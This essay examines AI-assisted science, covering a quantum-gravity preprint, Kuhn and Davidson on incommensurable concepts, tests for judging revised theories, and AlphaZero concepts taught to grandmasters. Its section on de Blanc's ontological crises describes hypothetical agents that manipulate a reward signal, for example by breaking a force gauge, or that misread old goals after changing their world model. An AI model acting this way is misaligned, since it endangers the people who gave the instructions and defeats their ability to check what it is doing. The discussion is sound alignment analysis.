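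OpenAI made a bolder claim when it described part of a 1,147-page manuscript as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit (2026) objected that the theory in that part has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model, and so has nothing to do with that model. He called the announcement a publicity stunt. The theory also uses a symmetry that physicists proposed in the 1970s for unifying the forces, so the idea behind it would not be new even if the manuscript flawlessly proved that such a theory exists.

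### A quantum theory of gravity

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which appeared on 25 November, is the strongest candidate for conceptual revision. It claims to give a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, wrote the preprint with months of help from GPT-6 Astra.

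In general relativity, the metric determines the distances and times between events, and it has a definite value everywhere. In a quantum theory of gravity it would not have a definite value, just as an electron has no definite position. Physicists would then need another way to say where and when something happens. Chandrasekaran uses a causal diamond, the region that a signal could pass through on its way from one event to a particular later event. Its boundary is formed by light rays spreading out from the first event and light rays converging on the second, which meet at a surface he calls the corner. He locates events relative to the corner and measures time with a "gravitational clock", which tracks how far along its path a light ray has travelled when it reaches the corner.

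He then follows a standard procedure for turning a classical theory into a quantum one. General relativity has constraints, equations that limit which boundary quantities can be chosen independently. He solves these first and keeps only the quantities that remain free. Then he replaces the classical relations between them with quantum ones. For example, a position q and a momentum p satisfy qp − pq = iħ, where ħ is a tiny constant, so they cannot both have exact values. Finally, he joins neighbouring diamonds to describe larger regions.

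One of his main claims is that this removes an infinity. Physicists usually calculate with gravitons by writing the answer as a series in powers of G, the strength of gravity, and some terms come out infinite. Chandrasekaran adds up the possibilities before expanding in G, and for one process, in which a pair of gravitons appears and disappears, he gets a finite answer. A much simpler calculation shows how the order can matter:

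∫₁^∞ dx / (x(1 + gx)) = ln(1 + 1/g)

For g = 0.01, the answer is about 4.6. Expanding the fraction in powers of g before integrating gives a first term of 1/x, whose integral from 1 to infinity is infinite.

He also derives both the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to the area A of its horizon, and a small correction proportional to log A. For a black hole of fixed mass, the correction's coefficient is 106/45, the value Ashoke Sen had found by another method. This agreement is a useful check, but it provides little evidence about the new concepts because the number comes from a standard coefficient for small quantum fluctuations around an ordinary black hole. Any theory that treats those fluctuations correctly should reproduce it.

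If the theory is right, it replaces a foundational concept, because spacetime no longer has one definite geometry. The area of a diamond's corner also comes in discrete steps if the diamond has a limited size. But physicists proposed both changes long ago in loop quantum gravity, which they have developed since the 1980s. Chandrasekaran cites earlier work on locating events relative to a boundary, solving the constraints along light rays and joining regions together. His contribution is to combine these ideas into what he presents as a complete theory of empty spacetime in four dimensions.

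Astra's contribution is less clear. Chandrasekaran credits it with helping to develop "several of the calculations and proofs" in a back-and-forth that used about 400 million tokens, but he does not say who proposed the approach. He had already worked on closely related mathematics, including in a 2022 paper with Roberto Longo, Geoff Penington and Edward Witten. In October he described how he had used AI for a different project, on black holes and information. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he said the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while AI agents work out calculations, try other approaches and revise arguments. If he worked the same way on gravity, he chose the changes to the concept of spacetime.

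### What other physicists made of it

The most detailed criticism came a day later from Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) accepts that the classical part of the calculation looks sound but argues that the preprint does not come close to establishing a quantum theory. There is more than one way to solve the constraints before making the theory quantum, and different choices will probably lead to different theories. A theory of gravity must also give the same physics whatever coordinates people use to label events. Oppenheim objects that Chandrasekaran assumes this as an axiom and does not show that any theory satisfies his axioms.

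Oppenheim also objects that the argument about black holes is circular. It depends on the claim that a limited region has only finitely many independent quantum states, but the proof of that claim assumes that a certain sum over those states is finite. The derivation of Einstein's equations relies on an operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs. If these objections are right, the preprint describes what a revised theory should look like without showing that such a theory exists.

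Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and see how the preprint dealt with each. They listed 21 and judged that the preprint solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He admits that he did not check every detail of their work. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that he also has a stake in the answer, since he defends a rival theory. But readers can check his main objections against the preprint themselves.

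Woit's reaction was harsher and less informative. In replies to comments on his post, he called the preprint worthless and asked why anyone should spend time on it. He said that in his long career he had seen thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity, and none had worked out. That is a good reason to expect this one to fail, but it does not identify a mistake. Woit found Craig's preprint interesting and praised the effort behind it, so he is not hostile to all physics done with AI.

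Two other physicists disagreed about whether the work makes any progress. Hontas Farmer of Chicago State University said it overlaps with published ideas and makes no new testable prediction, 张 reports. Nirmalya Kajuri thought it makes some progress but that a similar paper would have drawn much less attention before AI. He also said this much work would once have taken years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Farmer and Kajuri could both be right, because an AI system can greatly speed up the development of a framework without having invented it.

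At the end of November, the preprint had not been peer reviewed. It covers only empty spacetime, so a complete theory would still have to include matter. As Science 2.0 argues, a candidate theory that agrees with everything physicists already know still has to be tested against data that nobody has collected yet. For now, the preprint is evidence that AI can help a physicist pursue a conceptual revision, but only weak evidence that AI can propose one.

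### Whether training on consensus is a limit

Language models learn by predicting how texts continue, and developers then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. Shalyt and colleagues argue that both steps teach a model to produce what looks like good thinking to people who share a field's assumptions. Revolutionary work looks wrong to those people at first, and it may take years of persistence. Einstein worked on relativity for about a decade, while a model tends to move back towards the majority view when it detects that a field disagrees with it. Unlike Zahavy's argument about physical experience, this one implies that different training could solve the problem.

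The argument about prediction is too simple, because a model does not reduce its errors by always giving the most common view. If one text in a thousand defends an unpopular idea, a perfect predictor will also defend it in about one attempt in a thousand, and it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand independent attempts. Training on people's ratings is more likely to be a problem, because it can make answers that raters dislike much rarer. Even then, developers can run a model many times or ask it to defend a minority position, but they would still need a way to recognize which of the strange answers was worth pursuing.

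The year's results show that training on existing texts does not confine AI systems to accepted answers. Physicists had usually assumed that the gluon amplitudes were zero, and Erdős's conjecture had stood for 80 years. In both cases, a proof could show that the accepted answer was wrong. Developers can also reward a model for any proof that passes a check, however odd it looks, which creates an incentive to depart from the consensus.

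A new foundational concept has no such check when someone first proposes it. Its supporters and critics may disagree about the terms in which to judge it, as supporters of Ptolemy and Copernicus did. Results in mathematics therefore cannot show that AI systems are free of the limit Shalyt and colleagues describe. They do not show that the limit exists either, because people asked the systems for proofs and calculations, which they could supply without questioning the concepts.

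The quantum-gravity preprint fits the point about persistence better. Astra worked on it for months, but in a back-and-forth with Chandrasekaran, so it did not have to keep the project going alone. A more direct test would be to give an AI system the same amount of computing and let it choose an unpopular idea, decide each week whether to continue, and explain what would make it stop. If it dropped every promising idea as soon as it read the objections, Shalyt and colleagues would have much better evidence than they have now.

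## How to judge a system whose concepts have changed

People can rate a chess engine without following its play, because the usual method, the Elo system, needs only the results of games. If two players have ratings R_A and R_B, the first should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

points per game, so a lead of 400 rating points means about 0.91 of a point. A player who does better than this gains rating points. Nobody has to know why a move was good. Carter reports that the World Computer Chess Championship ended in 2024 because its organizers saw no research value in making unbeatable programs even stronger. Players now trust engines whose moves make no sense to them.

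This works because everyone agrees on what counts as a win before the game starts. In a scientific revolution, scientists may also change what they count as success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives Newton's theory of gravity as an example. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to explain how pieces of matter attract each other, and many rejected Newton's theory because it did not. Physicists who accepted the theory no longer counted this as a failure, because they had stopped treating the question as a proper scientific one. General relativity later answered it.

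### What incommensurability means

Kuhn recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend borrowed the word "incommensurable" from mathematics. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. But we can still compare their lengths as precisely as we like. For example, the diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long as the side.

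Kuhn likewise insisted that people can compare incommensurable theories, even though they have no common language into which they could translate both without loss. He later traced this to the way theories sort things into kinds. According to his "no-overlap principle", two kinds in the same theory can share members only if one kind contains the other. Dogs can all be mammals, for example, but no dog can also be a cat. Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's planets break this rule because both groups include Mars, but neither contains the other. A follower of Ptolemy therefore could not add the Copernican "planet" to his vocabulary without giving up his own.

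People also learn some terms together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that students learn "force" together with "mass" and "weight", by applying laws about springs and moving bodies to examples. A machine that changed its concept of force would probably change its concepts of mass and weight too, but it could keep its concepts of copper and Tuesday unchanged.

Feyerabend argued that "mass", "length" and "time" mean different things in Newton's theory and in Einstein's, so nobody can deduce one theory from the other, and their predictions cannot even contradict each other.

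### Five values and no formula

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn had written that proof cannot settle the choice between paradigms, and critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, replied that scientists do have good reasons for their choices and largely share them. He listed five characteristics of a good theory:

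- *Accuracy*: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- *Consistency*: it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories of related matters.
- *Scope*: it explains more than the facts it was designed for.
- *Simplicity*: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- *Fruitfulness*: it leads to new phenomena, or to new relationships among known ones.

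These values do not settle every choice, because each is imprecise and they can conflict. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the accepted explanations of falling stones, water pumps and drifting clouds all required a stationary Earth. Copernicus's system was simpler in one sense, because it needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motion, while Ptolemy's needed two. But predicting a planet's position took just as much arithmetic in either system.

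Even accuracy can favor one theory on some facts and its rival on others. Eighteenth-century chemists had to choose between the theory that burning consumes oxygen and the theory that it releases a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights in chemical reactions. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory did not. A chemist comparing the theories on accuracy had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

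Combining the values mechanically can fail even when everyone agrees on how the theories rank on each one. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. Then A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting values produces no winner. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes a more general result, which the philosopher Samir Okasha adapted from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. No rule that meets certain reasonable conditions can turn such rankings into a single overall ranking. A judge could escape this result by using more than rankings, for example by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity, but scientists disagree about such trade-offs.

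Kuhn trusted the collective judgement of scientists trained in the field to choose between theories. This is reasonable when people proposed both theories, since younger scientists can learn the new one and compare it with the old one. It is less helpful with a machine's theory if nobody in the field has learned its concepts. A vote among AI systems would be a poor substitute, at least if they had similar training, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

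### What Davidson's argument rules out

Carter worries that AI systems will express their knowledge in concepts that do not map onto human ones. In the extreme case, nobody could translate any part of a machine's theory. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that this case makes no sense.

Davidson first argues that to treat a series of marks as speech, an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and intentions to the speaker, which is hard to do in any detail without translating some of the marks. He also denies that a set of sentences nobody can translate could count as a theory because most of them are true, since people have no understanding of "true" that is independent of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a definition of truth for a language to produce a statement like this for every sentence: "*Schnee ist weiß*" is true if and only if snow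 is white. The second half translates the quoted sentence. If nobody can translate a language, nobody can complete these statements for it, so nobody can say what it would mean for its sentences to be true.

Davidson also imagines that people can translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto, but people cannot translate Plutonian themselves. He asks how anyone would know that the Saturnians were translating. The same question applies to AI today. Carter recommends a "translation layer" between AI science and human science, and a developer might well use a second AI system to explain what the first one has found. Because a fluent explanation would not show that the second system had understood the first, people would need an independent check, such as whether the explanation lets them predict what the first system will do.

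Davidson's argument is a stronger objection to calling an unreadable output a theory than to using that output. If a program printed meaningless symbols followed by the right settings for a chemical reactor, engineers could rate it by its results, as chess players rate an engine, but they would have no grounds for claiming that it had revised a concept. The argument also sets no time limit on translation. A theory that takes a team of physicists thirty years to translate is translatable in Davidson's sense, but the translation would come too late for anyone who has to decide this year whether to act on the theory.

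Davidson's argument allows for partial failure of translation. He grants that one language may have simple terms with no equivalent in another, and that people can understand the gap if they can translate most of what surrounds it. He accepts relativity's definition of simultaneity as an example of an idea that changed a whole science. But he doubts that anyone can draw a firm line between new concepts and new beliefs. If a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl", he may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, since both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands, or he may use the word differently. Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force a choice between such readings, and he concludes that partial failure does not help those who think truth is relative to a conceptual scheme.

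A machine that writes "no force acts on a falling stone" may have a false belief about force or a new concept of it. If it correctly predicts every measurement on falling stones, the claim that it has a false belief is harder to defend, though still possible. It is therefore better to establish what the machine gets right, in terms that it shares with the people judging it, before asking what it means by "force".

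### A machine that gives up gravitational force

At least four tests of a theory require little agreement about concepts. People can check whether the theory makes new predictions, reproduces the old theory's successes, and shortens the total description of the data, and whether its claimed conclusions can be formally proved from it.

Suppose a machine that has studied falling bodies and very accurate clocks no longer uses gravitational force. Instead it uses a quantity it calls *pace*, the rate at which a clock runs at a particular place. Near the ground, the pace at height h is 1 + kh, where k is about 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁶ per metre. The machine has one rule for motion: a ball thrown from one place and time to another takes the path on which a clock travelling with it would record the most time. (The machine is imaginary, but its theory is a simplified piece of general relativity.)

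**New predictions.** The theory implies that a clock at the top of a 100-metre tower gains about a nanosecond a day on a clock at the bottom. Newton's theory implies no such gain, but atomic clocks confirm the gain. Someone who doesn't understand the word "pace" can check this by comparing the two clocks' displays.

The two sides will describe the result differently. A user of the new theory will say that more time has passed at the top, while a Newtonian will say that something has made the upper clock run fast. Feyerabend thought that all observations depend on theory in this way. In his example, an Aristotelian takes "the ball fell down" to mean that the ball moved towards its natural place, while a Newtonian takes it to mean that gravity pulled the ball. But the two sides can still agree on which digits a display shows, and Feyerabend himself accepted that experiments can decide between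 incommensurable theories. His example was Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, which supported the theory that heat is the motion of atoms.

The predictions should also be ones that nobody used to choose the theory. Olivieri and Hernández do this in their benchmark by leaving one set of observations on each card out of the score that decides which theory wins.

A long record of success does not show that a theory's concepts are sound. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham described quite accurately how light passes through materials, although their ideas about how vision works were fundamentally wrong. Judging theories by their success can also lead people to reject a good idea too early. In the sixteenth century, it would have given them no reason to prefer Copernicus's theory.

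A new theory should explain why the old one worked as well as it did. In this case the machine has to show, without mentioning a force, that balls fall as Newton's theory implies.

Suppose a ball has to leave your hand and return to it after T seconds. If it stays in your hand, its clock gains nothing. If it goes up, its clock gains time because pace is greater higher up, but loses some because a moving clock runs slow, by a fraction v²/2c² at speed v. Consider paths on which the ball has a constant downward acceleration a. Its height after t seconds is ½at(T − t). Adding up the gains and losses over the flight gives

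- gain from height: kaT³/12
- loss from speed: a²T³/(24c²)
- net gain: (T³/24c²)(2c²ka − a²)

The net gain is greatest when a = c²k. Using the measured value of k, the machine has derived an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared from the behaviour of clocks, the same value Galileo's and Newton's successors had measured with falling weights and pendulums.

This is much more convincing than the clock prediction alone, because it draws on centuries of evidence about falling bodies. It also shows the new concept's limits. A compressed spring pushes a ball without changing the pace of nearby clocks in the way the rule would require, so the theory recovers Newton's results for gravity but not for springs, magnets or friction. The machine has replaced only the concept of gravitational force and still needs the other kinds of force.

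A new theory can reproduce an old theory's numbers without preserving the meanings of its terms. The machine can define "weight" as mass times c²k and get Newton's figures, but its "weight" is shorthand for a fact about clocks, not a pull. Feyerabend would add that requiring the old theory itself to be deducible from the new one would rule out every new theory that changed the meaning of the old terms. A new theory also shouldn't have to answer every question the old one did. Newton's theory would have failed that test because it gave no mechanism for attraction, and the oxygen theory because it could not explain why metals are alike.

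**Shorter description.** Shalyt and colleagues suggest that people might recognize a discovery they can't interpret by how much it compresses the data. Suppose astronauts have measured how fast bodies fall and how much clocks gain on 50 planets and moons, to three digits each. Someone who treats the two measurements as unrelated has to record 100 numbers, or about 1,000 bits at 10 bits each. The pace theory needs only 50 numbers, or about 500 bits, because each rate of fall follows from the gain of the clocks.

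A Newtonian judge might need 200 extra bits to state the new theory in Newtonian terms, leaving a net saving of 300 bits. With data from only 10 worlds, the theory would save 100 bits, less than the 200 extra bits needed to state it, so this judge would reject it. A judge using the machine's language, in which the rule about paths might take 20 bits, could accept it on the same evidence. With enough data, the choice of language doesn't matter here, but conceptual revisions often begin with very little data.

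The test also can't show that the new concept was necessary. A Newtonian could keep gravitational force, add the line "the rate of fall is c² times the clocks' gain per metre," and save nearly as many bits as the pace theory does. Description length doesn't include the work of calculating, which was half of what astronomers might have meant by simplicity when they compared Copernicus with Ptolemy.

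**Formal proof.** The calculation above covered only paths with constant acceleration. A proof checked in Lean could cover every path, height and duration, which no number of experiments could do. It would show that if pace varies as the machine claims, and if balls follow the rule, then they fall with acceleration c²k.

Lean would not certify that real clocks or balls behave this way, or that "pace" is worth having as a concept. Someone could define the "splendour" of a ball as its pace multiplied by the number of letters in its owner's name, and Lean would certify that doubling the number of letters doubles the splendour. Likewise, the Lean proofs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts give a reason to believe the theorems but not to adopt any new definitions in them. A person also has to read the definitions and axioms to know what a theorem means. If a system adds two contradictory axioms, it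 can prove any statement from them.

Shalyt and colleagues note that the theorem prover Lean is not designed to detect when axioms need replacing. They propose a "Reverse ITP", a kind of theorem prover run backwards. A model would suggest temporary axioms, derive their consequences, and change the axioms when the consequences contradicted each other or the data. This would test a set of axioms more severely than an ordinary proof does, but it would still rely on criteria such as consistency and prediction.

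Here is how four candidates would do:

| Candidate | Clocks on a tower | Falling bodies | Description | What a proof could establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory | wrong | right | short, but has to list the clock readings | motion follows from forces |
| Newton's theory with a clock law | right | right | short | motion follows from forces |
| Pace theory | right | right | short | motion follows from pace |
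| Neural network trained on both kinds of data | right near its training data | right near its training data | long, since every weight counts | little about clocks or balls |

The tests count against Newton's unaided theory and the network, but they barely distinguish the pace theory from the patched version of Newton's. Of Kuhn's values, fruitfulness distinguishes them best. If clocks run slower near the Sun, light passing it should be delayed, and the delay should bend its path by about 0.87 arcseconds. The patched theory predicts this bending only with the added assumption that light falls as matter does. The pace theory therefore suggests a new measurement, but the result refutes it. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the predicted amount, because gravity affects distances as well as clocks. An examiner who tested the theory only on clocks and balls would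 have missed this error and approved it.

### What the old instructions now require

A machine may pass all of these tests and still be dangerous to use, because people gave it its instructions before it changed its concepts. Suppose engineers told a machine that controls a lift to keep the total force on each passenger at zero. In Newton's terms, this describes a lift at rest, where gravity pulls the passenger down and the floor pushes her up equally hard. In a falling lift, the force of gravity on her is unbalanced. But once gravity no longer counts as a force, the passenger in the resting lift has one unbalanced force on her, the push of the floor, and the passenger in the falling lift has none. If the machine applies its new concept to the old instruction, it would have to make the lift fall to comply.

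*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when it replaces the ontology, or model of the world, in which someone defined its goal. In the paper's example, an agent is told to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature in terms of moving atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what the goal now refers to.

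One could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by trying to maximize a reward signal. The paper's objection is that people want changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. A lift controller rewarded whenever a force gauge reads zero could earn its reward by breaking the gauge.

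De Blanc explores solving this problem by translating the new model back into the old one. The agent's goal is a utility function U that assigns a number to each state of the old model, O₀. If a map φ turns each state s of the new model, O₁, into a state of O₀, the agent can judge s by U(φ(s)), the utility of the corresponding old state. If the map is uncertain, it gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages their utilities using those probabilities.

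To find φ, the agent compares how the two models behave. Each model has a matrix Tˣ for every action x, which gives the chance of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A, which gives the chance of each sensor reading. The agent also needs a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. It should then be able to predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old one, predicting there and translating the answer back. The agent chooses both maps to make this total as small as possible:

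Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which would make the matrices the wrong size to multiply. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

The worked case is a robot in a corridor. It believes the corridor has four cells, it can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer search, run ten times from random starting points, found this as its best map from new cells to old ones:

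| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave 1 to the fourth cell and 0 to the others, so the translated goal gives 1 to the fifth cell and 0 to the others. The robot goes to the right end, as most people would want.

The same method would probably save the lift passenger. A lift at rest responds to commands and affects its instruments in the same way whichever theory of gravity the machine uses, so φ should map "at rest" in the new model to "at rest" in the old one. The old utility function would then treat the lift as having zero total force on it, so the cable would stay intact.

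The translation starts to fail at the middle cell. If the robot translates that cell into the old model and back, the result is the middle cell with a probability of only 27.6%, and otherwise usually a neighbouring cell. The translation also makes predictions less accurate. A robot that steps right from the middle always reaches the fourth cell, but the translated prediction gives that cell only a 36% chance and the right end about 50%.

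That does no harm when the goal concerns the ends, but suppose the goal had been to stay in the left half of the corridor. The translated goal would give the middle cell a value of 0.503, so the robot would treat standing there as a gamble with an even chance of success, although it knows exactly where it is. The instruction leaves unclear whether the middle counts as part of the left half, and only the person who gave it can decide that.

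A worse failure is possible if the goal concerns something the sensors never detect. Suppose someone wants a coin in a sealed box to show heads, but the robot's actions and sensors cannot distinguish heads from tails. A map that swaps the two sides scores as well as one that keeps them, because the method is designed to ignore the labels on states and compare only how they behave. The robot could end up trying to produce tails. Real models have more structure, which would rule out many such swaps, but people often care about things that instruments measure badly, such as whether a patient is in pain.

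The paper describes its method as ad hoc and does not claim to have solved the problem. The method works only for models with a finite number of states, and the agent must keep the same sensors and motors. The search is also impractical for large models. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states, so a map between two models of that size would have about 10¹⁸ entries.

A theory can sometimes help match old concepts to new ones better than a blind search could. The calculation that recovered the acceleration of a falling ball also shows which facts about clocks correspond to the old word "weight". An old instruction therefore has a fairly clear meaning wherever the new theory recovers the old one, but it may have none elsewhere. Suppose a controller has orders to start the engines of two spacecraft, 300,000 kilometres apart, at the same moment. If the engines start together by the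 crews' clocks, special relativity predicts that observers moving at 30 kilometres a second relative to the spacecraft, along the line between them, will measure a gap of vL/c², or about a ten-thousandth of a second, between the two starts. Studying the two theories won't reveal which observer's time the person who gave the order meant, because that person assumed that all observers shared the same time.

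A cautious system would notice that its instruction could be translated in several ways and ask which was meant. People could test for this in advance by giving a system a new model of a simple world and an instruction that the model makes ambiguous, then seeing whether it asks or picks the reading that is easiest to satisfy. They can mark the answers in a case like the corridor, where de Blanc judged by intuition that the robot should stand at the right end, though one step short of it might be acceptable. People have that intuition because they understand both corridors. If they do not understand the new model, they cannot use intuition to check whether the system has translated their instruction correctly.

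## Whether people can learn concepts that a machine has formed

People could check such a system much better if they learned its concepts, but Carter doubts that they always will. He uses the term "legibility problem" for the risk that AI-generated science becomes incompatible with human understanding. He separates this from the problem of seeing inside a neural network, since someone might understand a theory without knowing how a system reached it.

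His argument has three main steps:

1. AI systems have no intrinsic reason to keep human categories.
2. They could revise a field's concepts within months or years, whereas earlier revisions took generations.
3. People can't put a discovery to use unless they can interpret it, so the rest would go to waste.

The first step is true of AlphaZero, since nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Yet McGrath and colleagues could predict many human concepts from its network. A shared problem can lead to shared concepts, since anyone who plays chess well has to notice threats to the king. Language models also learn from human writing, which should make their concepts even more like ours.

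The overlap is probably incomplete, though. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games into AlphaZero's network, then counted the independent directions in which the network's internal numbers varied. The raw positions varied in 728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games, but deep in the network the figures were 8,269 and 7,857. If the number of directions is a rough guide to the number of concepts, AlphaZero's play involves some concepts that human play does not.

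Carter's second step is plausible, but the slowness of past revisions is weak evidence for it. He alludes to the saying that science advances one funeral at a time. If that is true, much of the delay came from established scientists who would not change their minds, and students could have learned the new concepts sooner. Students now learn relativity within a few years. A system that replaced its basic concepts every few months would still do so faster than students could learn them. But experiments would slow the system down too, because a better theory of ageing doesn't shorten a ten-year trial.

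### A drug without a full explanation

Carter's own example, the diabetes drug metformin, counts against his third step. Herbalists in medieval Europe used the plant *Galega officinalis*, which contains the compound galegine. Researchers in the 1920s found that galegine was too toxic to use against diabetes (Rena, Hardie and Pearson, 2017, *The mechanisms of action of metformin*). Chemists made metformin, a synthetic derivative, at about the same time, and doctors began prescribing it in the 1950s.

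Doctors know that metformin makes the liver release less glucose and helps other tissues absorb more. Millions of people have taken it, although *Can Metformin Exert as an Active Drug on Endothelial Dysfunction* (2020) still described its mechanism as incompletely understood and even controversial.

Carter answers that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, while an AI discovery might not. Those experiments matter mainly because they showed doctors what the drug does to patients, and a trial can show that for a drug from any source. If a machine proposed a tablet for diabetes without giving reasons, doctors could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and compare their blood sugar with the other half's.

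Carter's argument is stronger when the benefit itself involves a new concept. Suppose the machine claimed that its tablet restores a quantity that only the machine can define. Nobody could design a useful trial until someone had connected that quantity with blood sugar, pain, survival or something else that patients care about.

### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn's later paper *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* offers a reason for optimism that people can learn such concepts, because it distinguishes learning a language from translating it. The French word *doux* applies to honey, soft wool, bland soup and a gentle slope. No English word covers the same range, but an English speaker can still learn to use *doux* correctly. Similarly, a historian can learn what eighteenth-century chemists meant by "phlogiston" and related terms, then teach those terms to students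 instead of looking for modern equivalents.

A machine's concept could therefore be untranslatable and still learnable. But Kuhn's learners had advantages. The old chemistry texts were written by people and describe substances that the historian can also see and smell, and a French speaker can correct a beginner who calls the wrong thing *doux*. Someone learning from a machine needs examples and a way to find out about mistakes. AlphaZero can provide both, because a learner can see what it would play in any position.

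### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues used this to run the most direct test so far. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, written as a vector v, that helps explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. Let z⁺ₜ be the internal numbers t moves into the line of play that AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ₜ the numbers at the same point in a line that it rated lower. The program looks for the v with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, such that

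v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Keeping the total small tends to set most of v's entries to zero, so the concept depends on few of the network's numbers. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so a working program must also require some minimum difference. For example, suppose the network stored only two numbers, space and material, and the chosen line led to (5, 2) while the other led to (3, 3). The vector (1, 0) gives 5 for the chosen line and 3 for the other, which suggests that AlphaZero gave up material to gain space. The real layer has 16,384 numbers, most of which have no names.

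The researchers searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned recently. They then filtered the results in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They found positions that illustrated each concept and picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should teach the student more than random positions from AlphaZero's games would.
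- *Novelty.* They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000. The method needs a student that does not already know the concept, so some of the rejected concepts were probably too familiar rather than too strange.

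*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, describes an attempt to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new ones. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

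| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could make a queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first, and two of four after studying AlphaZero's play.

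Schut and colleagues report an encouraging average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, however, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may only have learned to look for odd moves, but think that players this experienced already do so. One participant, Kramnik, had also studied AlphaZero's play for earlier research. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

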